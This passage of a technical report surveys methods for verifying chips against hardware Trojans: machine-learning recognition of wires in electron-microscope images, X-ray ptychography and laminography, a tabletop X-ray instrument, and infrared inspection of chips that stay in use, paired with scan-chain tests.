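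The results for familiar chips also depend heavily on a single layer of one chip, which supplied about two thirds of the image area for the first seven chips. SAMSEM recognises only wires. Gehrmann and colleagues left out vias because they consider them easy to detect by thresholding or machine learning, though the experience of Dorschel and colleagues at 28 nanometres was less encouraging.

Recognition can also take a lot of computing. SAMSEM takes 0.92 seconds per patch on an Nvidia H100, a processor for AI work. The trillion-pixel, square-centimetre layer in the earlier example would produce about 4.7 million overlapping patches, which one H100 would take 50 days to process. The work is easy to divide, so 100 processors could finish in half a day, but keeping up with a multi-beam microscope that scans the layer in 14 minutes would take about 5,000. Using two points per patch instead of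 five would cut the time by more than half. Gehrmann and colleagues were aiming for accuracy, so much faster software may be possible.

### Too few marked images

All the trained models need correctly labelled images, which are scarce. Labelling wires by hand is slow and error-prone. In a few places, the people labelling images for SAMSEM could not decide whether two wires touched. The original design files would settle such cases, but researchers who buy a chip rarely have them.

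Laboratories also rarely share their images, because publishing pictures of somebody else's chip may break copyright or licence terms. Gehrmann and colleagues released their models and software, but the images of only one of their 14 chips are public. Without shared images, it is hard to check results or build on them. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers in their survey.

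The shortage matters more because models transfer poorly to new chips. In the tests above, the U-Net's error rate rose tenfold on new chips and SAMSEM's nearly eightfold, though part of the increase came from lower-quality images. Training on a wider variety of chips seems to help. When Gehrmann and colleagues trained SAMSEM on one to six chips instead of seven, errors on new chips fell as the number of training chips rose, and the trend had not levelled off. A final model trained on all 14 chips made 0.62 errors per 100 wires on other images of those chips, but no unfamiliar chips remained to test it on.

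None of this shows how well the models would work on the newest chips, since the smallest structures in the SAMSEM images measured 20 nanometres. *Multi-Partner Project* (Lippmann, Baehr and colleagues, 2025) describes RESEC, a larger effort whose partners include the German chipmaker Infineon. It aimed to develop a complete reverse-engineering process, from sample preparation to netlist analysis, for chips of 40 nanometres and below, though the 40-nanometre generation was already old by then.

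Researchers can work around the shortage of labelled images by creating artificial ones. If they have a layout file, they can add realistic texture and noise to its shapes and take the correct labels from the file. They can also alter labelled images of one chip to resemble images of another, then train a network on them. Or they can use software to label new images automatically and train on those, although some of the labels will be wrong.

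Lee, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation*, made artificial images without a layout file. They cut 505 small images out of a larger SEM image of a smart-card chip (they do not give its manufacturing generation) and labelled the features with an older, unsupervised program. They then trained one network to generate new layouts and a second to turn a layout into a realistic SEM image. Together, the networks produced 5,000 images with matching labels. A U-Net trained only on these scored an IoU of 0.918 on real images, compared with 0.904 for a U-Net trained on 350 real ones.

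That is a small difference, and the comparison favoured the artificial pictures. Both U-Nets went through their training pictures 20 times, so the one with 5,000 pictures received about 14 times as much training. The other was still improving, with its IoU rising from 0.85 to 0.904 in the second half of its training. Another problem is that the test pictures probably show some of the same wires as the training pictures. The larger image has room for only 64 of the small pictures side by side, so the 505 pictures must overlap.

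Still, a network trained entirely on artificial layouts works to some extent on real images. This is useful because a chipmaker could train such a network privately and give it to an outside laboratory without handing over any images of the design. But Lee and colleagues measured only pixels, and they leave to future work whether artificial images reduce short circuits. They also tested only one chip, so their result does not show that artificial images solve the problem of transfer.

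The older program marked 99% of pixels correctly on metal layers, 94% on the doped silicon of the transistors and only 86% on polysilicon. *Histogram-based Auto Segmentation* likewise found much more noise in doped regions than in metal. The layers that contain the gates are thus the hardest to mark automatically, and the shortage will probably affect them most.

Karadağ and colleagues suggest producing better data by imaging open-source chips from factories whose design rules are also public. Several laboratories could prepare and image the same design in different ways and publish everything, including the correct answers. This would avoid the legal obstacles, though the images would represent only the processes that factories are willing to make public.

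### Finding the errors that remain

Even a very low error rate produces many errors on a large chip. If a chip has a billion vias and the software reads 99.9999% of them correctly, it still gets about 1,000 wrong. Error rates for wires are currently much higher. At SAMSEM's best rate of 0.62 errors per 100 wires, a chip with a million wires would have about 6,200 errors. At SAMSEM's rate for new chips, it would have about 55,000.

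How much these errors matter depends on what the netlist is for. If 1,000 errors are spread evenly over a billion vias, a block with 10,000 vias has about a 1% chance of containing one. An engineer who wants to understand that block can probably tolerate that risk. An inspector looking for a small malicious change anywhere on the chip has to investigate all 1,000, since any of them might be the change. Software for analysing netlists may also work poorly, because almost all published algorithms assume the netlist has no errors.

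An inspector without a layout file to compare the images with has to find mistakes using the chip's own regularities, starting with its geometry. Factories set rules for the width of wires, the gaps between them and the size of vias, so a wire that suddenly narrows to a quarter of its width is more likely to be a recognition error than a real feature. Researchers have also trained neural networks to spot places where the segmentation looks wrong.

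Electrical checks like those of Torrance and James catch many missed vias and bridged wires, because every gate input should normally have exactly one output driving it. But if the software swaps n1 with its neighbour, each input still has one driver and the netlist passes. It also passes if the software mistakes an inverter for a buffer, because both have one input and one output.

Software can also check for errors by comparing copies of the same cell. Averaging 100 copies reduces random noise to about a tenth, which gives a clear picture of what the cell should look like. The software can then flag any copy that differs, such as one where a speck of dust resembles a via. This works poorly for the wiring between cells, because its route rarely repeats.

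Karadağ and colleagues expect that people will always have to correct some of the output. They suggest that software should report a confidence score and flag where it needs human help, as SAMSEM does crudely when it flags a patch. They also think some errors may be easier to fix in the netlist than in the images. It helps that SAMSEM's errors are clustered, because a person could start with the few worst images. But people most need to see the errors that look convincing, and software may give those high confidence scores.

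The remaining option is to take more pictures. A second picture of the same surface helps if random noise caused the error. If polishing tore out a via, it will be missing from both pictures, and only another copy of the chip can show that it was there. Suppose the laboratory strips and images two copies, and the software misreads one via in a million on each. If the errors are independent, the two readings will differ on roughly 2,000 of the billion vias, which people can check. The chance that both readings are wrong about the same via anywhere on the chip is about one in a thousand.

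In practice, the errors will not be fully independent. The dark halos that caused errors in SAMSEM appeared in particular samples and images, and a second chip prepared and photographed in the same way could well have them too. If just 1% of the errors recur, about ten vias will be wrong in both readings, and comparing the readings will not reveal them. Preparing the second chip differently, or using different recognition software, should reduce that number.

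## Three-dimensional X-ray imaging by ptychography

X-rays pass through a chip, so a laboratory can in principle image every layer at once without taking the chip apart, which avoids torn-out vias, smeared copper and badly joined pictures. Their wavelength, 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres in most of this work, is also short enough to show the finest wires. But matter hardly bends X-rays, so good lenses are difficult to make. Holler and Guizar-Sicairos explain in *Pushing the capabilities of high-resolution X-ray 3D imaging* that the lens often limits the resolution of an X-ray microscope. Ptychography needs no lens between the chip and the detector. The detector records how the chip scatters the beam, and a computer works out the chip's structure from that record.

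### Making a flat image

Ptychography needs a coherent beam, in which the waves stay in step with each other, as in a laser pointer. The beam usually comes from a synchrotron, a large ring in which magnets bend the paths of very fast electrons and make them give off X-rays. Optics in front of the chip narrow the beam to a spot. Waves that pass through copper end up slightly out of step with waves that pass through insulator, so beyond the chip they reinforce each other in some directions and cancel in others. A detector several metres away records the resulting diffraction pattern. The chip then moves sideways by less than the width of the spot, and the detector records the next pattern.

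In its simplest form, the model that Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues (2026), in *BeST*, use for each pattern is:

    I_j = | F[ P_j × O ] |²

Here I_j is the brightness across the detector at scan position j. P_j is the probe, the beam centred on that position. O is the object, which describes how each point of the chip weakens and shifts the wave. F is the Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into sets of stripes, each with its own spacing, direction, strength and sideways position. Finely spaced stripes send X-rays out at wider angles, so information about fine detail lands far from the centre of the detector. The detector only counts photons, so it records the squared strength of each set of stripes but not its sideways position, known as the phase.

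An example with three points in a row shows why overlapping scan positions help. Let O be 1 at the point that has a wire and 0 at the other two, and let the beam cover two points at a time. For two points with values a and b, the Fourier transform is the pair a + b and a − b. If the wire is at the first point, the transform is 1 and 1. If it is at the second, the transform is 1 and −1. Squaring gives 1 and 1 in both cases, so this pattern can't show which point has the wire. The beam then moves along by one point to cover the second and third. The new pattern is 0 and 0 if the wire is at the first point, but 1 and 1 if it is at the second.

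A real image has millions of unknown points, so software finds them by repeated correction. It starts with a guess at the chip and the beam, and computes the wave that would reach the detector from one scan position. It keeps the phases of that wave, replaces the strengths with the measured ones, and calculates backwards to get a corrected patch of the chip. It then repeats this at the next position, where part of the corrected patch must also fit that position's pattern. After many rounds, the image should stabilize. Other programs, including the one by Gruen and colleagues, adjust the whole image in small steps that reduce the difference between the predicted and measured patterns. The Gruen program also corrects for stray X-rays, changes in the beam's brightness and errors in the recorded scan positions.

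Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe (2021), in *State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-ray Microscopy for Imaging of Integrated Circuits*, describe a scan of a chip of the 110-nanometre generation. The beam was 10 micrometres wide and moved about 3.5 micrometres at a time, so each point contributed to about six diffraction patterns. Recording almost 12,000 patterns over an area of 500 by 290 micrometres took 70 minutes, and the resulting image had a resolution of 40 nanometres.

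The image can be so much sharper than the spot because its pixel size depends on the detector:

    pixel size = wavelength × distance to detector / width of recorded pattern

With a wavelength of 0.1 nanometres and a detector 3.41 metres away, as in the experiment by Gruen and colleagues, a pattern 3.9 centimetres wide gives pixels of 8.8 nanometres. The real resolution is usually coarser. The outer parts of the pattern are faint and need a long exposure, and the instrument has to measure the chip's position to within a few nanometres throughout.

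### From flat images to a volume

A flat image adds up everything along the beam's path, so wires from all the layers appear on top of each other. Tomography, the principle behind hospital CT scans, separates them by combining views from different angles. If one wire is a micrometre above another, turning the chip by 10 degrees shifts the two relative to each other by about 170 nanometres, and the height difference can be calculated from the size of the shift. Each view supplies one thin slice of the volume's three-dimensional Fourier transform, and a full set of views fills it in.

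Tomography suits a thin pillar, which is equally wide from every side. A chip is a flat sheet, so at some point in the rotation the beam would have to pass through its full width. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) gives the penetration depth of its X-rays as about 30 micrometres, while a chip may be 10 millimetres wide.

Laminography solves this by tilting the chip and spinning it in its own plane, like a record on a sloping turntable, so that the beam crosses it at the same angle in every view. In the instrument that Levi and Aeppli describe, the beam is 61 degrees from the axis of rotation, so its path through the chip is always about 2.1 times the chip's thickness.

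However, the beam never crosses the chip from the side, which leaves a cone-shaped gap in the Fourier transform. In *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2019) filled the gap by limiting the materials that the chip could contain and favouring volumes made of uniform regions with sharp boundaries. The result was still blurrier vertically than horizontally. This matters for a netlist because vias run vertically, and a thin break between a via and a wire would be hard to see.

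Gruen and colleagues instead kept ordinary tomography but turned the chip through only 120 degrees. This avoids the views along the sheet, but it also leaves part of the Fourier transform unmeasured.

### The main experiments

Researchers at the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), made the best-known X-ray images of chips. PSI's *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits* summarises the first, from 2017. In 2019, Holler and colleagues demonstrated laminography. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports a record by Aidukas and others at PSI. Gruen and colleagues worked at DESY, a research centre in Hamburg.

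| Experiment | Sample | Resolution | Scan time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Light Source, 2017 | 22-nanometre processor; pillar about 10 micrometres wide, cut from the chip | 14.6 nm | About 24 hours |
| Swiss Light Source, 2019, overview | 16-nanometre logic chip with thinned silicon; square 300 micrometres wide | 500 nm | About 29 hours |
| Swiss Light Source, 2019, close-up | Same chip; circle 40 micrometres wide | 18.9 nm | About 53 hours |
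| Swiss Light Source, 2024 | Microchip sample, imaged by tomography | 4 nm | 40 hours |
| DESY, 2026 | 40-nanometre microcontroller thinned from the back; area about 42 micrometres wide | About 23 nm | Not stated |

The resolutions are not strictly comparable because PSI's researchers usually quote half the period of the finest repeating pattern they can resolve, while the DESY figure is based on how sharp a few selected edges look.

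For the 2017 experiment, the team bought an Intel Pentium processor in a shop for about $50. They had no design files for it, but they could follow the copper connections down to the transistors. *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution* (Robinson, 2017) reports that the narrowest lines were about 45 nanometres wide, three times the resolution. But IEEE Spectrum's *3D X-ray Tech for Easy Reverse Engineering of ICs* describes the image of the transistors' parts as fairly blurry, and adds that processing the data took about as long as the scan.

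For the 2019 close-up, the team recorded 2,872 views with 485 patterns each, about 1.4 million in total. The table's 2019 scan times are the time per view multiplied by the number of views; Levi and Aeppli give 30 and 60 hours. The researchers had marked the area with a small platinum cross to make sure they found the right place. Holler and Guizar-Sicairos recall their disappointment when none of the flat images showed the cross. It appeared only in the finished volume, where the software had separated it from the layers underneath. The final images showed every layer of wiring, including the lowest.

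As a test, the researchers also put a small flaw into the design file for the wiring layer closest to the silicon and compared the file with the image. Levi and Aeppli write that the difference was immediately obvious. The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew where the flaw was, and they had changed the file rather than the chip.

The 2024 experiment improved the resolution by correcting for small movements of the beam. A sharp image needs many X-rays, but the beam or the chip may move during a long exposure. The team therefore took several short exposures at each position, found from them that the beam was wobbling slightly, and used software to correct for the movement before adding the exposures together. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to image thicker samples at fine resolution.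 The depth over which the simple model holds shrinks with the square of the resolution, so going from 15 to 4 nanometres makes it about 14 times shallower. A method borrowed from optical microscopy, which accounts for how the waves spread inside the sample, extended this depth at least tenfold.

Other groups are now reaching similar detail. *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* reports a resolution below 8 nanometres with a beam focused by mirrors. The 2026 paper also lists what still blurs images at that scale, including an unsteady beam and waves that are not perfectly in step.

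Gruen and colleagues had trouble with scan positions. The usual procedure, which reconstructs each flat image separately and then combines them, produced streaks and broken wires on their data, and they judged the result unsuitable for further analysis. They instead fitted a single volume to all of the roughly 508,000 diffraction patterns at once, so that every view had to be consistent with the same chip. The scan positions from the two procedures differed by about 12.5 nanometres on average, more than the width of a pixel. The new method made repeated wiring patterns and individual contacts visible.

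Reconstructing the volume normally takes a great deal of memory because it contains 16 billion points. Gruen and colleagues described it with at most 160 million soft-edged ellipsoids, whose projections are quick to calculate from any angle. This reduced the storage 15-fold, to 7.7 gigabytes. The reconstruction still took 35 hours on one Nvidia H200 processor, for an area less than half as wide as a human hair.

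### Speed and access

*High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography* (Batey, Rau and Cipiccia, 2022) describes a method used at the Diamond synchrotron in Britain that saves time by keeping the sample moving during the scan instead of stopping at every position. The team recorded up to 9,000 patterns a second and scanned a cube 20 micrometres wide in less than three hours. This scan is probably the source of the figure of about three hours for "20 cubic microns" in Andrew Huang's 2024 post on infrared inspection. The cube's volume is 8,000 cubic micrometres, so Huang's figure understates it by a factor of 400.

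These volumes are still tiny. The 2019 close-up covered about 1,260 square micrometres in 53 hours. At that rate, a square centimetre would take nearly 500 years. At its resolution, the scan produced about 4,000 distinct points of the volume per second, while Zeiss's 61-beam electron microscope produces 1.2 billion pixels per second at its fastest setting. The comparison leaves out the delayering that electron microscopy requires, and the X-ray scan captures all the layers together, but these advantages are small compared with the difference in speed.

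Levi and Aeppli write that the technique can map the whole wiring of the most advanced processors, and that this takes "more than a day". Their own scan times support this claim only for small areas or coarse images. They later concede that scanning a whole chip at the highest resolution would be impractical, and recommend taking a coarse overview first and then zooming in on areas of interest. That is sensible for finding a fault in a known place, but a complete netlist requires a fine image of the whole chip.

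Brighter sources should make scans much faster. In the 2019 experiment at the Swiss Light Source, only a few per cent of the X-rays were coherent enough to use. PSI has since upgraded the synchrotron, which is expected to increase the usable X-rays 40-fold. This matches the estimate in Physics Today that the 40-hour scan of 2024 could in theory take one hour. Holler (2026), in *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS*, reports that the beamline has entirely new optics and a fast shutter to cope with the higher power, though he still describes the increase in power as expected.

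Levi and Aeppli hope that better sources and optics together will eventually provide 10,000 times as many X-rays. If the whole gain went into speed, imaging the square centimetre would take about 18 days. Detectors, motors and computers would have to keep up. Aidukas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that X-ray methods are too slow to inspect chips on a large scale. They propose using the structure of chips, which have flat layers and mostly straight wires, to choose which views to record and how long to expose each one.

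Few places can do this work. Levi and Aeppli count the Swiss Light Source among the 15 brightest sources of coherent X-rays built by 2022. PSI lets outside researchers and companies apply for time on its instruments, but they have to bring the chip to Switzerland. Visitors may spend hours of their allotted time looking for the right spot.

AI may shorten that search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026) reports a trial at Argonne National Laboratory in which researchers gave an AI agent its task in ordinary language. The agent used live ptychographic images to choose where to scan next and found the boundary between two regions of a chip. Such a system saves time without changing how the software reconstructs the image.

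### Why finer images need a much higher dose

The exposure needed per square micrometre rises with the fourth power of the improvement in resolution. Seeing details half as wide, for example, takes 16 times the exposure. The wave crosses half as much copper in each detail, so the shift that distinguishes copper from insulator is half as large. Photon counts vary at random, just like electron counts, so detecting a signal half as strong takes four times as many photons. These photons also have to pass through a quarter of the area, which raises the exposure by another factor of four.

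By this rule, going from 14.6 to 4 nanometres takes almost 180 times the exposure. The rule is also consistent with Levi and Aeppli's forecast that 10,000 times as many X-rays would give 2-nanometre resolution in less time than 19 nanometres took, since that improvement should need about 8,100 times the exposure.

A brighter source shortens the scan, but the chip must still receive the same number of photons for a given resolution, so beyond some point radiation damage may limit the image more than scan time does. Better software, detectors and choices of view can reduce the number of wasted photons, and Aidukas and colleagues expect their plans for faster scanning to lower the dose too. Even with these improvements, telling copper from insulator will require a minimum number of photons.

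### How non-destructive is it?

X-ray ptychography leaves the sample in one piece, so another laboratory can examine it again. In that sense, it is fair to call the measurement non-destructive, as researchers routinely do. But an inspector wants to know whether the chip will still work, and so far that has depended as much on how the sample was prepared as on the X-rays.

The 2017 team cut their pillar out of the processor with an ion beam, which destroyed the processor. Tomography with views from all sides generally requires cutting out a sample in this way. Laminography does not, but the 2019 researchers used a chip that was out of its package and had polished its silicon down to 20 micrometres. Gruen and colleagues also exposed their chip and thinned it from the back. A thinned chip can in principle still function, since the polishing removes only silicon underneath the transistors, but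 someone would have to reconnect, support and cool it. This would be especially difficult for a large processor in a complicated package.

Higher-energy X-rays would pass through thicker silicon, so the laboratory could remove less of it, but copper would affect them less, so the images would have weaker contrast. Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* reported in 2017 that scanning a complete off-the-shelf chip would require a more powerful X-ray source than the team had.

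The X-rays can damage the transistors even if the preparation does not. *Radiation Services & Products*, a guide from the Austrian testing laboratory Seibersdorf Laboratories, explains that radiation creates electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, including the one that separates a transistor's gate from its silicon. Some of the charge stays trapped there, so the transistor switches at a different voltage and leaks more current. Signals arrive early or late, and at a high enough total dose the chip stops working.

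A working chip would probably not survive a scan fine enough to recover its netlist. Levi and Aeppli mention that too much exposure can deform a chip and that software needs to correct for this. Trapped charge should disrupt the transistors at much lower doses than those that visibly deform the chip. The published experiments tested image quality but not whether the chips still worked, so the dose at which a given processor fails remains uncertain. Aidukas and colleagues describe imaging chips in operation as a future possibility.

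Coarse scans are more promising. By the fourth-power rule, a 500-nanometre image needs about half a million times less exposure than an 18.9-nanometre one. The 2019 overview did not reduce exposure nearly that much, since its scanning time per square micrometre was only about 130 times shorter than the close-up's. With a weaker beam or shorter exposures, a laboratory might survey a chip without harming it. The images would show the thick upper wiring and the chip's general arrangement, but not the fine wires that connect neighbouring gates.

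For now, X-ray inspection shares the main weakness of delayering, because the laboratory examines a sample rather than the chips in use. Its large advantage is that the images contain no polishing scratches or missing vias from a badly removed layer. The sample also remains available if two parties disagree about what an image shows.

### Reconstructing a chip from fewer measurements

Taking fewer views, or fewer patterns per view, would reduce the time and the dose, but many different volumes may then fit the measurements equally well. The software needs information about what a chip normally looks like to choose among them.

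Simple assumptions are already common. Holler and colleagues used them in 2019 to fill the gap left by laminography. *LamiGauss* (Chen, Biguri and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs flat objects from very few views by building the volume from soft-edged blobs, much as Gruen and colleagues did. Such reconstructions tend to contain false structures, so the program filters out the usual kinds at the start to avoid using blobs to represent them.

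Neural networks can learn much more detailed expectations. They suit chips because the factories' design rules make the wiring very regular. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* uses this regularity as prior knowledge to shorten the scan and the computation. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) combines a physical model of the scan with a network that learns from the measurements themselves, and reports reducing the total time by a factor of up to 9.57.

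These savings could matter a great deal, but they carry a particular risk for security inspection. Suppose an attacker has removed one via from a row of identical ones. The gap is visible with a full set of measurements, but with a tenth as many, its effect on the diffraction patterns may be no larger than the noise. Volumes with and without the via would then fit the data almost equally well, and a network trained on thousands of complete rows would tend to fill in the missing via. The image would look clean and plausible, and the recovered netlist would match the designer's intended circuit rather than the altered chip.

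The usual scores would not reveal the mistake. One score in the 2023 laminography study was the bit-error ratio, the share of points that the software assigns to the wrong material, using a densely sampled reconstruction as the reference. At a resolution of 18.9 nanometres, the 2019 close-up contained about 740 million distinct points. A via 40 nanometres wide and tall would occupy about ten of them, so inventing one would change the ratio by about one part in 74 million. A better test would be to make small, known changes to real chips and count how many the network erases.

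In the meantime, an inspector can use software to calculate the patterns that the reconstructed chip should have produced and compare them with the measured ones, including some held back from the reconstruction. A clear mismatch in one area suggests that the network's reconstruction is wrong there. This check can't catch a change that left no clear trace in the measurements. The inspector could also use the fast reconstruction as an overview and then scan suspicious areas in full, along with others chosen at random so that an attacker can't predict which areas will get only the fast scan.

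### X-rays without a synchrotron

Ptychography needs a bright, coherent beam. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) notes that such a beam is typically available only at a synchrotron. A much smaller source could make these beams available elsewhere. *An Ultra-Compact X-Ray Free-Electron Laser* (2020) proposes a compact X-ray laser and lists chip inspection and reverse engineering among its possible uses.

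Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have instead built an X-ray microscope that works without a coherent beam. They deposit a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip and aim the beam of an electron microscope at it. The platinum gives off X-rays from a spot less than 100 nanometres wide, which cast a shadow of the wiring on a detector. The wiring is about 10 micrometres from the spot and the detector is 256 millimetres away, so the shadow is 25,000 times as large as the wiring. Software combines shadows from different angles into a three-dimensional image.

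In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) used this instrument to image about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre-generation chip in just over 10 hours. They achieved a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres and clearly resolved wires 160 nanometres wide. The scan was 20 times faster than an earlier one of the same region and collected 40 times as many photons. Less than two hours of data would have given a similar image. The improvement came from replacing a 240-pixel detector with one that has over four million pixels. However, the old detector also measured the energy of each X-ray, which could help identify materials.

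The same questions about damage arise here. In *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) stress that they imaged a region without cutting it out of the larger circuit. But the sample that Fonseca and colleagues reused had lost material on both sides, leaving six circuit layers and 8.6 micrometres of silicon.

The NIST instrument already shows finer detail than commercial X-ray scanners, which typically resolve 300 nanometres to a micrometre. A chipmaker that needs to find a fault within a day could use such an instrument in its own laboratory. Fonseca and colleagues expect an improved electron beam to double the resolution, to about 40 nanometres, which is still too coarse for the lowest wiring of the most advanced processors.

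## Infrared inspection of chips that stay in use

In Andrew Huang's infrared in-situ inspection, an inspector photographs a working chip through its back without damaging it or removing it from its circuit board, so the chip can stay in use. The images are less detailed than those from electron microscopes or X-ray ptychography. They are far too coarse to recover a netlist, but they can put an upper limit on how much extra circuitry the chip could contain beyond its design. The foundation NLnet, which funded the work from October 2022 to May 2025, describes the aim in *Silicon verification* as a hardware counterpart to checking the digital signature on a piece of software.

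### Seeing through silicon

Silicon absorbs a photon that has enough energy to free an electron from its place in the crystal, which takes about 1.1 electronvolts. A photon's energy in electronvolts is roughly 1240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres. A photon of green light at 550 nanometres has about 2.3 electronvolts, so silicon absorbs it. At 1100 nanometres the energy is only 1.13 electronvolts, and nearly all the light passes through. The change is gradual because absorption near the threshold also requires a vibration of the crystal. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, puts the transition between 1000 and 1100 nanometres.

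Ordinary camera sensors are also made of silicon and detect light by absorbing it, so they lose sensitivity at the wavelengths where the chip becomes transparent. The method therefore depends on a narrow band in which the chip lets through enough light and the sensor can still detect it. At 1000 nanometres, a typical sensor has a tenth of its peak sensitivity, and 0.3 millimetres of silicon lets through about a tenth of the light. Huang concludes that the signal is about 100 times weaker than with visible light, but the light has to cross the silicon twice, so the loss at that wavelength is probably closer to 1000-fold. He compensated with brighter lamps and exposures of several seconds.

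Consumer cameras have a filter that blocks infrared. In *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, the bunniestudios blog version of his paper, Huang shows how to remove this filter from a $180 inspection camera. He found that LEDs with a wavelength of about 1050 to 1070 nanometres work best. At shorter wavelengths, reflections from the chip's outer surface obscure the image, and beyond 1100 nanometres the sensor picks up too little light.

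The method also relies on chips being mounted with the wiring facing the circuit board and the bare back of the silicon facing up. Manufacturers often mount small phone chips this way, as well as many high-performance processors. Infrared light enters through the back, reflects off the metal and returns to the camera. The light reaches the lowest metal layer first, so that layer makes up most of the picture. *Designing The Light Source for IRIS*, a later post on Huang's blog, bunniestudios, credits the photographer Fritzchens Fritz with the idea of using an ordinary camera. Fritz's pictures include an infrared image of the 5-nanometre processor in Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card.

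### Why the limit is about a micrometre

Finely spaced stripes deflect light to wide angles, as they do X-rays in ptychography. When light hits stripes a distance d apart head-on, the sine of the deflection angle is the wavelength divided by d. A lens can show the stripes only if it collects both the deflected light and the light that goes straight on. Its numerical aperture, NA, is the sine of the widest angle it accepts. The best case is light that arrives at a slant, so that the straight beam just enters one edge of the lens and the deflected beam just enters the other. The lens then covers twice the range, and the finest spacing it can show is:

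    d = wavelength / (2 × NA)

With an NA of 0.5, the limit equals the wavelength, as IRsweep's *highly spatially resolved 15µm measurements with the IRis F1* (2022) notes for a different infrared instrument. At 1050 nanometres, the limit is about one micrometre. A lens in air cannot have an NA above 1, so even a perfect one could not show stripes less than half a micrometre apart.

Cheap equipment resolves less detail. The system in *Open-IRIS* (Becker, 2025) was built for under $1,000. On a standard test target, it resolved 3.47 micrometres with a 20x lens and 5.34 micrometres with a 5x lens.

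A lens of solid silicon pressed against the chip could resolve finer detail, because light has a shorter wavelength inside silicon. A reader of *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* passed on an estimate that such a lens might resolve 50 to 65 nanometres with scanning optics. That looks optimistic, because silicon shortens the wavelength about 3.5 times, and the formula then gives about 150 nanometres for an ideal lens. Huang liked the idea but did not know how hard the lens would be to make.

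### From single pictures to whole chips

Huang's first published pictures, from 2023, included one of a touchscreen chip on an iPhone circuit board. At 1.67 micrometres per pixel, its memories and data converters were easy to pick out, while the logic was a textured grey area. His sharpest picture, of a 55-nanometre chip, had pixels of 1.13 micrometres and showed individual transistors in the large circuits that drive the chip's external connections. Ordinary gates are much smaller; a standard cell of the 28-nanometre generation is about 0.8 micrometres tall, which is less than one pixel in that picture.

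Huang had composed and focused each of these pictures by hand, and picked the sharp ones from dozens of blurred ones. By 2024 he had built a machine that scans a whole chip automatically. bunniestudios' *Archive for the ‘IRIS’ Category* describes how the machine moves a microscope across the chip in steps. At each step, it focuses within a couple of seconds and photographs an area 0.8 millimetres wide. Vibrations blur the pictures, and Huang lives above an underground station, so he scans at night when the trains have stopped.

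Huang gives the speed as seconds per square millimetre, but his other figures suggest tens of seconds. A chip of a couple of dozen square millimetres needs a few hundred pictures, and *IRIS*, the slides for a December 2024 talk by Huang (nicknamed bunnie), allows up to ten seconds for each. At two to ten seconds per picture, 200 pictures of a 24-square-millimetre chip would take between 17 and 83 seconds per square millimetre. A square centimetre would take between half an hour and a little over two hours, still far faster than X-ray ptychography. The automated machine cost about €5,000, and a manual version costs less than €300.

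Features smaller than the resolution limit still scatter light, in a pattern that changes with the direction of the lamp. The machine therefore moves its lamps around the chip. Huang thinks the changes in the pattern could help distinguish types of gate, even though the gates themselves remain blurred.

On a 130-nanometre chip, each standard cell shows up as a distinct blob, and Huang sees a reasonable chance of counting every gate. Much of that chip's area is filler cells, which compute nothing. On a 22-nanometre chip, a gate can be as small as a few pixels. Huang estimates that an inspector could still tell that a region of such a chip contains no more than a couple of dozen extra flip-flops. The rough back of the 22-nanometre sample blurred the image, so a polished sample might allow a tighter limit.

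These judgements were made by eye, without a measured error rate. In December 2024 Huang was still trying to train a neural network to count the gates and estimate the uncertainty of its count. Noise, dirt and scratches all increase that uncertainty.

An inspector with a picture of a genuine chip can compare the chip against it instead of counting. An added block of memory or a small processor would be obvious. Huang expects that even a hardware Trojan of 10 to 100 cells would probably be visible, because layout software would shift the neighbouring cells to make room. But an attacker with full control of the layout could keep those cells in place, and might disguise one type of gate as another.

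### Why the pictures need an electrical test

A tester can use a scan chain to check what the pictures miss. The scan chain links the chip's flip-flops into a long line, so the tester can load any pattern of bits, let the chip run for one clock tick, and read out the result. Suppose two flip-flops feed the NAND gate in the earlier example, and the gate's output goes to a third flip-flop. The tester loads 1 and 1 and should read 0 from the third, then tries the other three combinations. If a wire goes to the wrong place, at least one result will usually be wrong.

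Trying every input pattern becomes impractical for large clusters of logic. If 60 flip-flops feed a cluster, it has 2^60 possible input patterns, and applying them all at a billion per second would take over 36 years. Factories need only a small selection of patterns because they are looking for accidental defects.

A malicious chip poses a different problem, because it can be designed to pass scan tests. A scan requires a signal that puts the chip into test mode, and a Trojan can respond to the same signal. The chip could contain an unaltered copy of the circuit that the Trojan changed, and connect that copy only during tests. It would then produce the correct output for every test pattern.

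But cheating takes extra gates, so Huang combines the test with imaging. A cheating chip must contain the unmodified circuit, the malicious version and something to switch between them. If the smallest circuit that could fake the test is larger than the largest one that could go unnoticed in the image, the two checks together rule out the fraud.

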